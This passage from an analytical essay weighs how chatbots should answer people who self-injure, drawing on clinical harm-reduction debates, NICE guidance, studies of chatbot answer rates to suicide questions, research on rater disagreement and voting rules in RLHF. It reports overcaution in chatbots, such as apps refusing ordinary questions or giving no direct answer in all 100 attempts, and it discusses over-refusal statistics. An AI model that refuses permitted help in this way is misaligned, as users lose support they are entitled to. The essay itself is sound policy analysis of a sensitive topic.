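Harm reduction can also affect people other than the patient receiving it. Self-injury can spread among patients. In the 1990s, Pearce worked at a specialist unit that used harm reduction and had trouble with patients copying one another. Staff would also have to live with having provided the means if a patient died.

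The patient may also be harmed. Many people who self-injure believe they are worthless and deserve punishment, and a nurse who helps them do it may seem to confirm this. Pickard and Pearce add that long-term self-injury is strongly associated with suicide, so anyone who proposes moving away from prevention has to meet a higher burden of proof.

Their objection to safety education matters most for chatbots. Sullivan borrows the idea of harm reduction from drug services, but most people who use drugs are not trying to damage themselves, so they have reason to use safety advice as intended. Someone who self-injures intends damage and can use the advice to cause it. "We cannot assume knowledge is benign," they write, and they point out that medically trained people have a higher suicide rate than the general population.

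That last comparison is weak evidence, because doctors also differ from other people in their access to lethal means and the strain of their work. The drug analogy deserves more weight. Still, a person who self-injures to get through the night usually wants a limited injury, and has as much reason as a drug user to avoid a catastrophic one. The danger comes when that intention changes or was different from the start.

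Sullivan answered most of these points in his thesis. He says that self-injury also spreads on wards that forbid it, and that patients can take restrictive care to mean that nobody cares what they think. On education, he argues that people can misuse many kinds of knowledge, that patients have a right to understand the damage they are doing, and that the information is easy to find online.

The last of these arguments supports frankness less than it seems to. If the user can easily find the facts by searching, an answer adds little danger, but a refusal also withholds little from her. The choice then depends on where she will look next and whether that source is better or worse than the chatbot.

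### Which premises hold for a chatbot

Pickard and Pearce limit their conclusion to hospitals and call it "uncontroversial" to encourage reflection, responsibility, aftercare and even safer self-injury in the community. A chatbot user is at home, where nobody could stop her, and a chatbot cannot hand her anything to injure herself with. So even the critics might let a chatbot give the advice.

But they use "community settings" to mean outpatient care, where the clinician knows the patient, can judge her state of mind and will probably see her again. A general-purpose chatbot may have only her message. It could ask whether she is suicidal, but Sullivan himself says suicidal intent is extremely hard to rule out. He cites research suggesting that about half of all suicides occur among people clinicians would consider low risk.

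A chatbot also can't provide supervision or follow-up. If a patient's injuries get worse after a nurse has explained how to limit the damage, the nurse can change the plan. A chatbot might remember the conversation, but it will not see the wound or notice that the user has stopped writing. Alison also had to attend therapy, whereas a chatbot user can take the safety advice and ignore the rest. The chatbot's one practical advantage is that it is available at night, when the clinic is closed.

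Sullivan's second premise is also weak here. Much of his argument depends on the harm done by observation and restraint, and a chatbot that declines to answer neither observes nor restrains her. Refusal can be hurtful and may leave her less safe, but it doesn't take away her liberty. The first premise still applies, because she may depend on self-injury to cope. The fifth does too, though it shows only that a tradeoff can be acceptable.

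On a ward, other patients may copy someone who self-injures. With an AI system, the risk of contagion comes from giving the same default response to a very large number of people, including some who have never self-injured and are only curious.

These gaps matter much more for some requests than for others, as the earlier threshold for frankness, p/(1 − p) < C/F, can illustrate. Suppose that for a question about wound care, the harm of a damaging answer (F) is 5 and the harm of withholding a useful one (C) is 2. Frankness is then the better policy unless more than about 29% of askers would be harmed. For a question about lethality, if F is 1,000 and C is 1, the limit falls to about 0.1%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a chatbot can answer a question about wound care without knowing much about the person, while advice on safer self-injury seems to require knowledge of the person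 that a clinician has and a chatbot lacks.

### What the guidelines recommend

The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) makes a similar distinction in its self-harm guideline. It tells mental health professionals to discuss coping strategies and distraction, self-care, wound hygiene and aftercare, possible complications of self-harm, and the effect of alcohol and drugs on the urge to self-harm. It makes no recommendation about safer ways to self-harm.

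NICE's *Evidence review for harm minimisation strategies* (2022) looked for studies comparing people who received harm reduction with people who did not, and found none that qualified. The mostly descriptive studies in Gunnarsson and Moberg's review do not fill this gap. The NICE committee therefore relied on its members' knowledge and experience. They thought safer self-harm could be useful to some people who injure themselves often, but worried that it might seem to endorse self-harm. They made no recommendation for or against it.

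The committee also declined to recommend substitutes. In its members' experience, people who self-harm tend not to find substitutes useful, and may be reminded of self-harm by them or regard them as a form of it. This position is closer to NSUN's than to the surveyed clinicians'. There is some evidence for substitutes from one London service, where 92.1% of patients whose records mentioned harm reduction had found it helpful, and substitutes were the most common type. But these patients made up only 3% of those with a record of self-harm.

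The guideline's conditions are harder for a chatbot to meet. Under the guideline, professionals should consider harm reduction only for someone already in ongoing care, as part of a wider plan for recovery, and after agreeing it with the person, the wider clinical team and, where appropriate, the family. The committee feared that harm reduction advice given on its own could imply that nobody expects the person to recover, and could encourage more self-harm, especially in people with no history of it. The woman in the example has not mentioned a clinician, and she does not want her family to know.

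Taken literally, these conditions would rule out even a chatbot's advice on wound care. But NICE wrote them for professionals planning someone's treatment, and the woman already has an injury that needs care tonight. The committee worried that people given aftercare advice might stop seeking help, so it wanted the advice to include when and how to get it. A chatbot can include that information, but it is harder to see how it could meet the conditions if it offered anything like Alison's program.

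Official advice on suicide is more restrictive. In its safe messaging guidelines, the World Health Organization advises against describing suicide methods in detail and recommends pointing people to crisis resources.

### Evidence for caution

Restricting access to highly lethal means is one of the better-supported ways to prevent suicide. Zalsman, Hawton and colleagues (2016), in *Suicide prevention strategies revisited*, reviewed ten years of research and found that the evidence for it had strengthened. Restriction can work even when other means remain available, because many suicidal crises are short and not everyone looks for an alternative. NICE recommends that safety plans include removing or restricting lethal means.

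Supporters of a cautious default can argue that information works in the same way. A refusal would not stop a determined person from finding the answer, but it might slow down someone in a brief crisis. This is only an analogy, since the research concerns physical access, and access to objects is easier to restrict than access to information.

The case is less clear for self-injury without suicidal intent, where Sullivan fears that people deprived of their usual means will turn to something worse. But in comments on his paper collected by the Science Media Centre, one expert said some people report that without the means they sometimes don't self-harm, and discover that they can tolerate distress better than they expected. Both probably happen, to different people or to the same person at different times.

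Seeing self-harm online also seems to carry some risk. Arendt, Scherr and Romer (2019), in *Effects of exposure to self-harm on social media*, surveyed 729 young adults twice, a month apart. Those who had seen self-harm on Instagram by the first survey were more likely to report self-harm and suicidal thoughts in the second. People who are already struggling may come across more of this content, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that. A feed of images also differs from a written answer to someone who already self-injures, so the study is better evidence against volunteering details than against answering a question about infection.

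### What the early forums showed

People were getting frank answers from strangers online well before they could get them from AI. Public message boards about suicide existed by the 1990s, and one Usenet group became notorious because its regulars treated suicide as a legitimate personal choice and discussed methods openly. They defended the group as a place where people could say what they were thinking without being judged or sent to a hospital.

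This defense has some support. In *Life on the Line*, Miller and Gergen (1998) followed a bulletin board on suicide for 11 months and found that participants gave one another a great deal of help and empathy. Miller and Gergen judged these exchanges better at sustaining people than at changing them.

Critics charge that the same openness helped people die. Scheeres (2003), in *A Virtual Path to Suicide*, reported on a 19-year-old student who killed herself after getting advice from the Usenet group. Her parents, like Adam Raine's, later campaigned for new rules. Baume, Cantor and Rolfe (1997), in *Cybersuicide*, had already warned that posting a suicide note to an online audience could commit an ambivalent person to going through with it.

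Whitlock, Powers and Eckenrode (2006), whose work Pickard and Pearce cite, found more than 400 message boards about self-injury, used mostly by girls and young women. They concluded that these boards, too, gave isolated adolescents essential support but might normalize self-injury and teach members more dangerous forms of it.

None of this can show whether the boards saved more people than they harmed, because people who died could not describe their experience and people who got better had little reason to keep posting.

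Forums mixed support with information about methods because members could write whatever they liked, and when a moderator closed a forum, members lost both. A chatbot's developer can try to separate the two by letting the chatbot talk openly about why someone self-injures and what the urge is like, while declining to explain methods. Users would still lose some of what forum members valued, since a chatbot has never experienced self-injury. And if the limits feel like a refusal, users may go back to forums, where support and information about methods are still mixed.

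### How chatbots answer in practice

Later work has used a study led by Ryan McBain of the research organization RAND as a baseline. According to *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025), his team wrote 30 questions about suicide and asked 13 mental health clinicians to rate how risky a direct answer to each would be, from very low to very high. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each and recorded which of the 9,000 replies were direct answers.

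The chatbots mostly matched the clinicians' risk ratings at the extremes. None gave a direct answer to any very-high-risk question, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones, though Gemini did so only 25% of the time. However, HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the odds of a direct answer were not statistically different for low-, medium- or high-risk questions compared with very-low-risk ones. ChatGPT often answered questions about lethality but often failed to answer a request for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts.

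Those models were from late 2024. In March 2026, several of the same researchers repeated the test with five chatbots, and in October they published the results in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The study compared the apps the public uses with the direct access developers use to build their own products. The researchers collected 30,000 replies and classified them with an AI model that agreed with human coders 96.3% of the time.

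The table gives the percentage of direct answers for the three chatbots in both studies. The 2025 figures come from Petrova, and the 2026 figures are calculated from Cantor and colleagues' results for each question.

| Chatbot | Risk level of question | 2025 study | 2026, consumer app | 2026, direct access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | High | 78 | 41 | 61 |
| ChatGPT | Very high | 0 | 6 | 0.2 |
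| Claude | High | 69 | 61 | 95 |
| Claude | Very high | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Gemini | High | 20 | 85 | 65 |
| Gemini | Very high | 0 | 14 | 16 |

Gemini went from the most cautious of the three to the most direct, while ChatGPT's app became much more reserved about high-risk questions. A user who learned in 2025 which chatbot would answer could no longer rely on that a year later. Gemini's app also began answering nearly all the very-low-risk questions, correcting one clear case of excessive caution.

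Chatbots no longer avoid all direct answers to very-high-risk questions, although a single question about lethality accounts for most of the change. It drew 125 of the 138 direct answers that the five apps gave at this risk level, and 83 of those came from Gemini. The apps answered the other very-high-risk questions directly about 0.5% of the time.

The five chatbots together directly answered 24.8% of very-high-risk questions through direct access, compared with 4.6% in their apps. The difference was clearest for Claude, which directly answered 48% through direct access and none in its app. Much of the caution the public sees therefore seems to come from the app's instructions and filters, which another company building on the same model does not automatically get. Cantor and colleagues tested direct access with no added instructions, so finished products probably fall between these results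 and those of the apps. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a test in which 48% of commercial chatbot apps never redirected suicidal users to emergency services.

Chatbots can also still be too cautious. When a user reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok's app gave no direct answer in 100 attempts, although the same model always gave one through direct access.

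In an interview for Harvard Gazette's *How close are we to having chatbots officially offer counseling?*, McBain suggested that chatbots might answer adults' questions up to the high-risk level, with a lower limit for minors, and never answer very-high-risk ones. By that standard, most of the table's direct answers to high-risk questions would be acceptable for adults. The clinicians rated only the risk of answering, not the harm of refusing, which matters most to people who want chatbots to answer frankly by default.

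Both studies leave out much of the dispute over self-injury. All 30 questions concern suicide or things someone might use for it, and none is about caring for a wound, riding out an urge or self-injuring more safely. The researchers also sent each question with no conversation before it. McBain thinks a chatbot should treat a sequence of messages differently from any one of them alone, such as when someone mentions suicidal thoughts and then asks about a method and its lethality. The same reasoning could help the woman with the wound, if an earlier message had made clear that she was trying to get through the night.

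## Measuring disagreement: how far harm judgments follow group lines

Arguments over defaults usually treat people who self-injure, bereaved parents and clinicians as groups with one position each. If the members of each group did agree, a company could consult one representative of each. Researchers have tested a similar assumption by having many people score the same material for harm and checking whether the scores cluster by group. Very little of that material concerns self-harm, so the results are only indirect evidence about the case of the woman with the wound.

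### Dividing up the variation

Most rating projects collect three to five ratings per conversation. If developers keep only the majority answer, they lose any record of who disagreed. Much of the newer research builds on DICES, a dataset that preserves this record. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how 123 people in the United States judged the same 350 conversations, in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers discarded 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104 ratings of every conversation. They also recorded each rater's gender, age group and ethnicity as stand-ins for experiences that are hard to measure directly.

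The raters' majority vote differed from a safety expert's label in 34% of the conversations. In most of these (30% of all conversations), the expert considered the conversation unsafe and the majority considered it safe. The experts are not necessarily right, since trained professionals, including psychiatrists, also disagree among themselves.

With this many ratings, researchers can estimate where the variation comes from. A simple model of the score H that rater i, a member of group k, gives to item j is

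Hᵢⱼ = μ + vⱼ + gₖ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the average of all scores, and vⱼ is how much more or less harmful than average people find item j. gₖ is how far group k's average lies from the overall average, and uᵢ is how much stricter or more lenient rater i is than the rest of that group. eᵢⱼ covers everything else, including careless mistakes and a rater's particular reaction to one item. If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the variance of the scores, so each part accounts for a share of that variance.

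Suppose four people score two frank answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). The numbers are invented.

| Rater | Experience | Answer about wound care | Answer about lethality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has self-injured | 15 | 55 |
| B | Has self-injured | 35 | 75 |
| C | Bereaved parent | 25 | 65 |
| D | Bereaved parent | 45 | 85 |

The overall average is 50. The two answers average 30 and 70, each 20 points from 50, so their variance is 20² = 400. The two groups average 45 and 55, so their variance is 5² = 25. Within each group, one person is 10 points stricter than the group's average and the other is 10 points more lenient, so the variance is 10² = 100. The total variance is 525. Differences between the answers account for 76% of it, individual differences within groups for 19%, and group membership for 5%.

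The parents are stricter on average, but B, who has self-injured, considers both answers more harmful than C does.

### What raters' traits explain

Real ratings show a similar pattern. For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to score 150 prompts on a scale like this one, imagining that an AI assistant had answered each one helpfully and accurately. They also collected each rater's demographics, values, moral views and capacity for empathy.

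Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime, self-harm or harm to children, explained about 27% of the variance in the scores. The raters' traits explained about 2%, or 7% when the model included interactions between traits. People who used social media more or had encountered more abuse online tended to give higher scores, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones.

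Raters disagreed most about items whose average harm rating was middling to fairly high. One of the most divisive prompts was a question on what the academic literature records about how people self-harm. Part of this pattern comes from the scale itself, because an item can average close to 0 or 100 only if nearly all raters agree.

Li and colleagues point out that their design limits how much raters' traits can explain, so the 2% figure doesn't mean that people hardly differ. They oversampled borderline prompts, but their set still ran from the plainly harmless to the plainly harmful, which creates a lot of variance that has nothing to do with who is rating. In the example with four raters, suppose the two answers had averaged 45 and 55 instead of 30 and 70. The variance due to the answers would fall from 400 to 25, and the group share would rise from 5% to 17%, although the groups would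 still be 10 points apart.

A rater's trait also stays the same from one prompt to the next, so on its own it can explain only whether the rater is strict or lenient overall. A rater who is strict about self-harm and lenient about drugs may appear average overall.

Individual differences were consistent enough to help predict a person's scores. Li and colleagues showed AI models 100 of one person's scores and had them predict the other 50. GPT-5's predictions were off by 19.5 points on average, compared with 25.6 when it was given the group's average scores instead and 38.6 for random guesses. Using a person's own scores rather than the group's averages reduced the error by about a quarter, but the remaining error was still large. This method also required 100 ratings from each person, which a chatbot doesn't have when a new user sends a first message.

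Other datasets also suggest that demographics are a weak guide to individuals. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) fitted models like the one above to eight sets of safety ratings. Adding age, gender and, where available, ethnicity reduced the unexplained differences between raters by about 5% on average. Adding raters' cultural region instead had about the same effect. In the example with four raters, the comparable figure is 20%, because group membership accounts for 25 of the 125 units of variance between people.

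The influence of demographics also depends on what people are judging. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares DICES with several other datasets and reports only a weak link between demographics and safety ratings. The link was strongest, especially for age, when people rated how doctors communicated with patients. Replies to someone in distress may be more like those conversations than like attempts to provoke a chatbot, so the DICES result may understate how much groups disagree about self-harm.

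Better information about raters does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Who and What?* (2026), only two rater characteristics predicted toxicity scores in all three parts of the data, and both are almost restatements of the score: whether the rater was fine with seeing the particular post, and whether they thought it should be removed.

### Insiders, outsiders and disagreement within a community

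Age and gender are crude stand-ins for experience. Some researchers instead compare insiders, who belong to the group the material is about, with outsiders, who do not. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 social media-style posts about eight groups, including Muslims, Jewish people and women. For each post, three insiders and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to the group it was about.

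Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues use the term "missed harm" for when outsiders don't see a harm that insiders report, and "amplified harm" for when outsiders see harm in something insiders consider benign. Outsiders more often missed harm in posts about Asian people. For posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, they tended to give higher toxicity scores than insiders did. For Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, missed and amplified harm were more evenly balanced. A company therefore can't correct for outsiders' views by making all its rules stricter or all of them more lenient.

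Some of this disagreement would occur even if insiders and outsiders thought alike, because three people are a small panel. If 20% of a community would call a post toxic, two panels of three drawn at random from that community would reach different majority verdicts about 19% of the time. The 27.5% figure therefore overstates how far the communities diverge, but chance is unlikely to explain all of it, since the differences between the two sets of scores were statistically significant.

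The terms "amplifying harm" and "missing harm" also take the insiders' judgment as the standard, which is a problem when more than one group has lived experience. If people who self-injure are the insiders, a bereaved parent who objects to wound-care advice is amplifying harm, but if bereaved parents are the insiders, the people who want the advice are missing harm. The ratings cannot show which description is right, because choosing the insiders means deciding whose judgment should count.

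Insiders also disagree with one another. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) studied how chatbots treat disabled people, using four raters who all had lived experience of disability. Two of the four judged each of 525 prompt-response pairs, and they disagreed about whether the response was harmful in 143 cases (27.2%). That figure is almost the same as the one in *ModelCitizens*, though probably by coincidence, since the tasks differ.

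The four raters agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping, and least about pity and erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters). Their inter-rater reliability on pity was 0.09, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each rater also tended to give the highest harm ratings to the kinds of prompt closest to their own disability. If the same holds for self-harm, raters might agree about advice that would plainly worsen an injury but not about whether an expression of concern is kind or condescending.

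A fifth person, who had experience of testing AI systems for failures but not of disability, settled the 143 disputes, judging 57 of the responses harmful and 86 safe. Kim and colleagues report that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than the raters whose experience matched the type of harm. For the disputed responses, then, someone from outside the community decided what the dataset would record as the community's view. Kim and colleagues recommend using several adjudicators in future and acknowledge that four raters, some of whom co-wrote the paper, cannot represent all disabled people.

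Members of a targeted group disagree even more about reclaimed slurs, which some of them have adopted as terms of solidarity or pride. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women judge posts containing a slur that their own community had partly reclaimed, with 100 posts for each of three slurs. The questions included whether the slur was derogatory and whether the rater would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech. Inter-rater reliability was 0.33 or lower for every question about every slur.

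Chance and colleagues recruited through organizations for people who work in AI, so their raters were probably more alike in education and knowledge of content moderation than the communities as a whole, yet they still disagreed. Interviews suggested that personal history was part of the reason. Missing context also contributed. Two raters gave one post opposite labels because one took it to be about Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. With so few raters, the study cannot show what proportion of each community holds each view, but it gives good reason to doubt that membership alone qualifies someone to provide the correct label.

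Some disagreement in such data comes from raters misunderstanding the task rather than from differences in values. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, reanalyzed the DICES ratings by fitting a simple set of rules to each rater's decisions. They found that some raters had labeled a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply.

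Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user, a case the instructions did not settle. Clearer instructions could have removed some disagreement, but whoever wrote them would have had to decide whether changing the subject is an acceptable response. People who argue about how a chatbot should respond to suicidal thoughts face a similar question.

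### Why a spokesperson may not represent a community

These results suggest that "the community's view" is often a range of views. A spokesperson who states one position can report the typical view, or what they think it is, but not how widely opinions vary.

In the example with four raters, if each person who has self-injured is paired with each bereaved parent, the parent is stricter in three of the four pairs. Real differences can be much smaller. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate 1,000 AI-generated images and the prompts behind them. When people rated how harmful they personally found an image, a woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher score than a man, where 50% would mean no difference. A company that consulted one woman and one man would learn little about how women and men differ.

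Narrower groups can be more cohesive. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means members agree more with one another than with outsiders. The ratio was 1.04 for people aged 18 to 27, but 1.39 for Black people in that age range. Members of a group with a high ratio can still disagree a good deal, because the ratio is relative and agreement across the whole study was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

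People with experience of self-harm are similarly divided. The lived-experience network NSUN defends harm reduction, but one of the teenagers in the British self-harm program objected even to teaching wound care. Varadarajan and colleagues gave survey participants short descriptions of ways people use AI for emotional support, based on the Reddit posts they had collected. People who had recently had suicidal thoughts identified more strongly with every description than other participants did, but no description resonated with a majority of the whole sample.

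The people who speak publicly for a group may also differ from the rest of it. Parents who blame a chatbot for their child's death have more reason to campaign for restrictions than parents who don't, and someone who found a frank answer harmful may not want to join a network that defends frankness. Advocates can still give strong arguments and describe harms that outsiders overlook, but a company that wants to know how many people share a view has to survey the group more widely.

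A group's distribution of judgments doesn't show what a particular member thinks either. Oesterling and colleagues warn against using the group patterns in their analysis to predict individual decisions, partly because everyone belongs to several groups whose patterns may conflict. For example, the woman with the wound may also be a nurse, a mother and a bereaved sister.

### When a small average hides a large difference

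An advocate for an affected group could reply that averages are the wrong measure, because the group may agree with everyone else about most items and disagree strongly about the few that matter most to it.

A simple calculation supports this objection. Suppose the four raters score 20 answers instead of two. The two groups give the same average score to 19 of them but differ by 60 points on the one about wound care, so the average gap across all 20 is only 3 points. If the answers and the individuals vary as much as before, the group term gₖ explains about 0.4% of the variance. Adding a term for each group's reaction to each answer raises the share explained to about 8%. A researcher could reasonably report that group membership hardly matters, even though it would decide how a chatbot should answer the woman.

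Li and colleagues looked for effects of this kind by letting the weight of each type of prompt vary with raters' traits, and found only small ones. For example, white raters' scores rose slightly more than other raters' when a prompt involved self-harm. But the prompt types were broad, so the analysis could have missed a large gap on a single question.

Saakyan and colleagues looked for disagreement on individual items. They sorted countries into four sets by their values, such as whether people lean traditional or secular, and called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one set would probably consider it unsafe. Roughly 10% of items met this definition in most of the datasets where they could make this comparison. One was a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church, which all five raters from a more traditional set of countries considered harmful and none of the eight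 from a more secular set did.

The 10% figure is a rough estimate. "Probably" means a chance of more than 50%, and the share drops to about 3% if the threshold is raised to 70%. Saakyan and colleagues also accepted as few as three ratings from a set of countries, and on most of the graded scales they counted any score above "completely safe" as unsafe. Even 3% would mean about 30 misjudged items in every 1,000, mostly affecting people whom the rater pool had left out.

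Rastogi and colleagues also found small average differences between groups, with large exceptions. They simulated an ordinary safety check by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one ethnic group and five from everyone else. Out of 450 images chosen to test for bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters would each probably have flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters would have passed. A check that relied on a typical mix of raters would have missed about one in 18 of the 450 images for each of these groups.

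Both findings can be true because group membership can predict little about how strict a person is overall but a good deal about how they rate certain items. A company therefore needs to compare groups question by question. For self-harm, that would mean separate comparisons for wound care, coping with urges, safer self-injury and lethality, with enough people from each group that a gap on one question is unlikely to be due to chance. None of these studies groups its raters by whether they have self-harmed or lost someone to suicide, so the size of the gap on any of those questions is unknown.

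### Who is missing from the samples

Minors are missing from these ratings. The youngest raters in Rastogi and colleagues' study were 18, and several of the other teams recruited adults through online platforms or professional networks. The ratings therefore provide no direct evidence of how a 14-year-old would judge a frank or a cautious reply, even though protecting children is one of the main reasons people give for caution.

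People in crisis are also missing from these studies, partly because of sensible precautions. Li and colleagues' rating task took a median of 65 minutes, and they excluded eight of 108 people for failing attention checks. Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Someone in acute distress is unlikely to sign up for such a task and might fail these checks if they did. Rastogi and colleagues let raters skip images, and Chance and colleagues let participants withdraw at any time. It would be hard to justify withholding these protections, but they may remove the judgments of the people the material affects most.

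Varadarajan and colleagues' survey shows that researchers can reach adults who have had suicidal thoughts in the past year. But the participants answered from memory, and people may judge a crisis referral differently on the night they receive it than months later. Bereaved relatives can describe what happened to someone who died, but they may not know what that person would have wanted. The samples are also geographically narrow; Li and colleagues, for instance, recruited only in the United States.

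AI models did poorly in two studies as stand-ins for human raters, though companies might be tempted to use them where raters are missing. Saakyan and colleagues tested four models, and in the dataset that covered all four sets of countries, the models did not consistently beat a rule that always answered "unsafe". Rastogi and colleagues told a model which demographic group to represent, and its scores had a correlation of only about 0.23 with that group's real scores. Most of these models were small, and stronger ones may do better. But researchers would first need ratings from real teenagers or people in crisis to check whether a model can stand in for them.

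## Combining judgments into a single default

Even after a perfect survey of the affected groups, a company would still have to set one default from many conflicting judgments. To do this it needs an aggregation rule, a procedure such as a voting rule that turns many people's judgments into one decision. Different rules can produce different defaults from the same judgments, and the usual way of training chatbots already applies one of them, often without anyone having chosen it.

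### Five rules and one invented case

Suppose a company is choosing a default for messages like the one from the woman with the wound. It considers three options: refuse and refer (R), talk supportively without practical detail (S), or answer frankly (F). It asks 100 people to score each option from 0 to 10. In this invented example, everyone within a group gives the same scores, though real groups are not unanimous.

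| Group | People | R | S | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried relatives | 46 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| People who self-injure | 34 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Clinicians | 20 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

Plurality picks the option that the most people rank first. R wins with 46 first places, ahead of F with 34 and S with 20.

Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time and picks the one that beats each of the others. S beats R by 54 to 46, because the clinicians and the people who self-injure both prefer it, and it beats F by 66 to 34. R, the plurality winner, loses to both S and F.

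Borda count gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking, in this case two for first place, one for second and none for last. S gets 120 points, R gets 92 and F gets 88.

The mean score adds up everyone's scores and divides by 100. R averages 4.74, S 4.46 and F 4.40, so R wins narrowly.

Maximin picks the option that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. R and F each leave one group at 0, while the lowest score for S is 3, so it picks S.

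Given the same opinions, two rules therefore pick refusal and three pick supportive talk. Pairwise majority and Borda count don't measure how strongly the relatives feel. The mean does, but it lets a large gain for one group make up for leaving another at 0. Maximin ignores how many people are in each group, and would still pick S if the relatives made up 98 of the 100 people.

The company also had to decide whom to survey. Relatives are the largest group in its sample, but they would probably send few of these messages. Suppose the company reweights the groups to match the people who send them, with 10 relatives, 70 people who self-injure and 20 clinicians. The means become 1.5 for R, 4.1 for S and 8.0 for F. F, the frank answer, now wins under every rule except maximin, which still picks S.

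The default therefore depends heavily on how judgments are combined and whose judgments count. A company that says it asked the people affected and averaged their answers has made both choices, and changing either could have changed the result. Counting only the people who send messages isn't neutral, because it gives no weight to a bereaved mother who has never used the chatbot. Public-input exercises have the same problem, since someone has to decide whom to invite.

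### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It is tempting to conclude that no fair rule exists, and people sometimes cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem as proof. The theorem is narrower than that. It concerns rules that take any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options and produce a consistent collective ranking. For two or more people (but finitely many), no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

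- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences always become the collective ones.

Borda count fails the second condition, which matters for chatbots. Suppose the company adds a fourth option, a refusal with slightly different wording, and everyone ranks it just below the original refusal. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, R gets 192 points and S gets 174. Adding the reworded refusal switches the default from supportive talk to refusal, whereas pairwise majority would still pick S.

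The theorem doesn't apply to rules that use scores, as long as a point means the same thing for everyone, which is a big assumption. If it holds, the mean score meets all three conditions.

The theorem also doesn't rule out good results when people's rankings follow a pattern. R, S and F lie on a line from cautious to frank, and each invented group likes an option less the further it is from the group's favorite. When everyone's preferences have this shape, pairwise majority cannot produce a cycle, and it picks the favorite of the person in the middle. Here that person is a clinician, although clinicians are the smallest group.

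Real preferences may not fit on a line. One user in Tang and colleagues' study, for example, preferred blunt refusals to gentle ones. If all 34 people who self-injure agreed with her and ranked S last, a majority would prefer something else whatever the company chose: R would beat S by 80 to 20, S would beat F by 66 to 34, and F would beat R by 54 to 46.

One way out of such a cycle is to randomize. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the "maximal lottery", a random mixture of options that no other option or mixture beats on average. In this cycle, it would give the frank answer 60% of the time, refuse 32% of the time and offer supportive talk 8% of the time. That might be acceptable for a one-time decision, but a chatbot would draw again for every message, so a user who kept asking would have about a 94% chance of getting the frank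 answer within three tries.

### The voting rule inside ordinary training

Much of a chatbot's default behavior comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of replies, and a second program, the reward model, learns to score replies in a way that predicts which one raters will choose. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score well. Developers usually pool the comparisons without tracking who made them. Companies rarely hold an explicit vote on a default, but *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the result of this process as a "hidden ballot in the loss function", meaning that the formula used for training works like a voting rule.

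Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this rule is roughly Borda count. Their proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs of replies, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted average win rate against the others matches the rate at which raters chose it. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank replies by average win rate, which is their Borda count on a different scale.

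In the invented case, supportive talk wins 60% of its comparisons, refusal 46% and the frank answer 44%. Training would therefore push the chatbot toward supportive talk. The reward model would also score refusal above the frank answer, although 54 of the 100 people prefer the frank answer to refusal.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a chatbot that advises high school students about college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, so most students have slightly less to read, but a few miss information they need to afford college. The researchers call a user's family income "hidden context" because it affects the choices users make as raters but isn't included in the reward model's data.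 Whether a rater has self-injured would be hidden in the same way.

Borda count tends to give extreme preferences less weight than averaging people's utilities would. That hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Actual training departs from the theorem in several ways. For example, Halpern and colleagues note that many developers first reduce the ratings for each pair of replies to a majority vote. The rule then becomes Copeland's, which ranks replies by how many pairwise contests they win. S would still win, but F would move ahead of R.

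A real reward model must also use what it learned from a small set of comparisons to score replies that nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can break even the most basic guarantee, that if every rater prefers one reply to another, the model will score the preferred reply higher.

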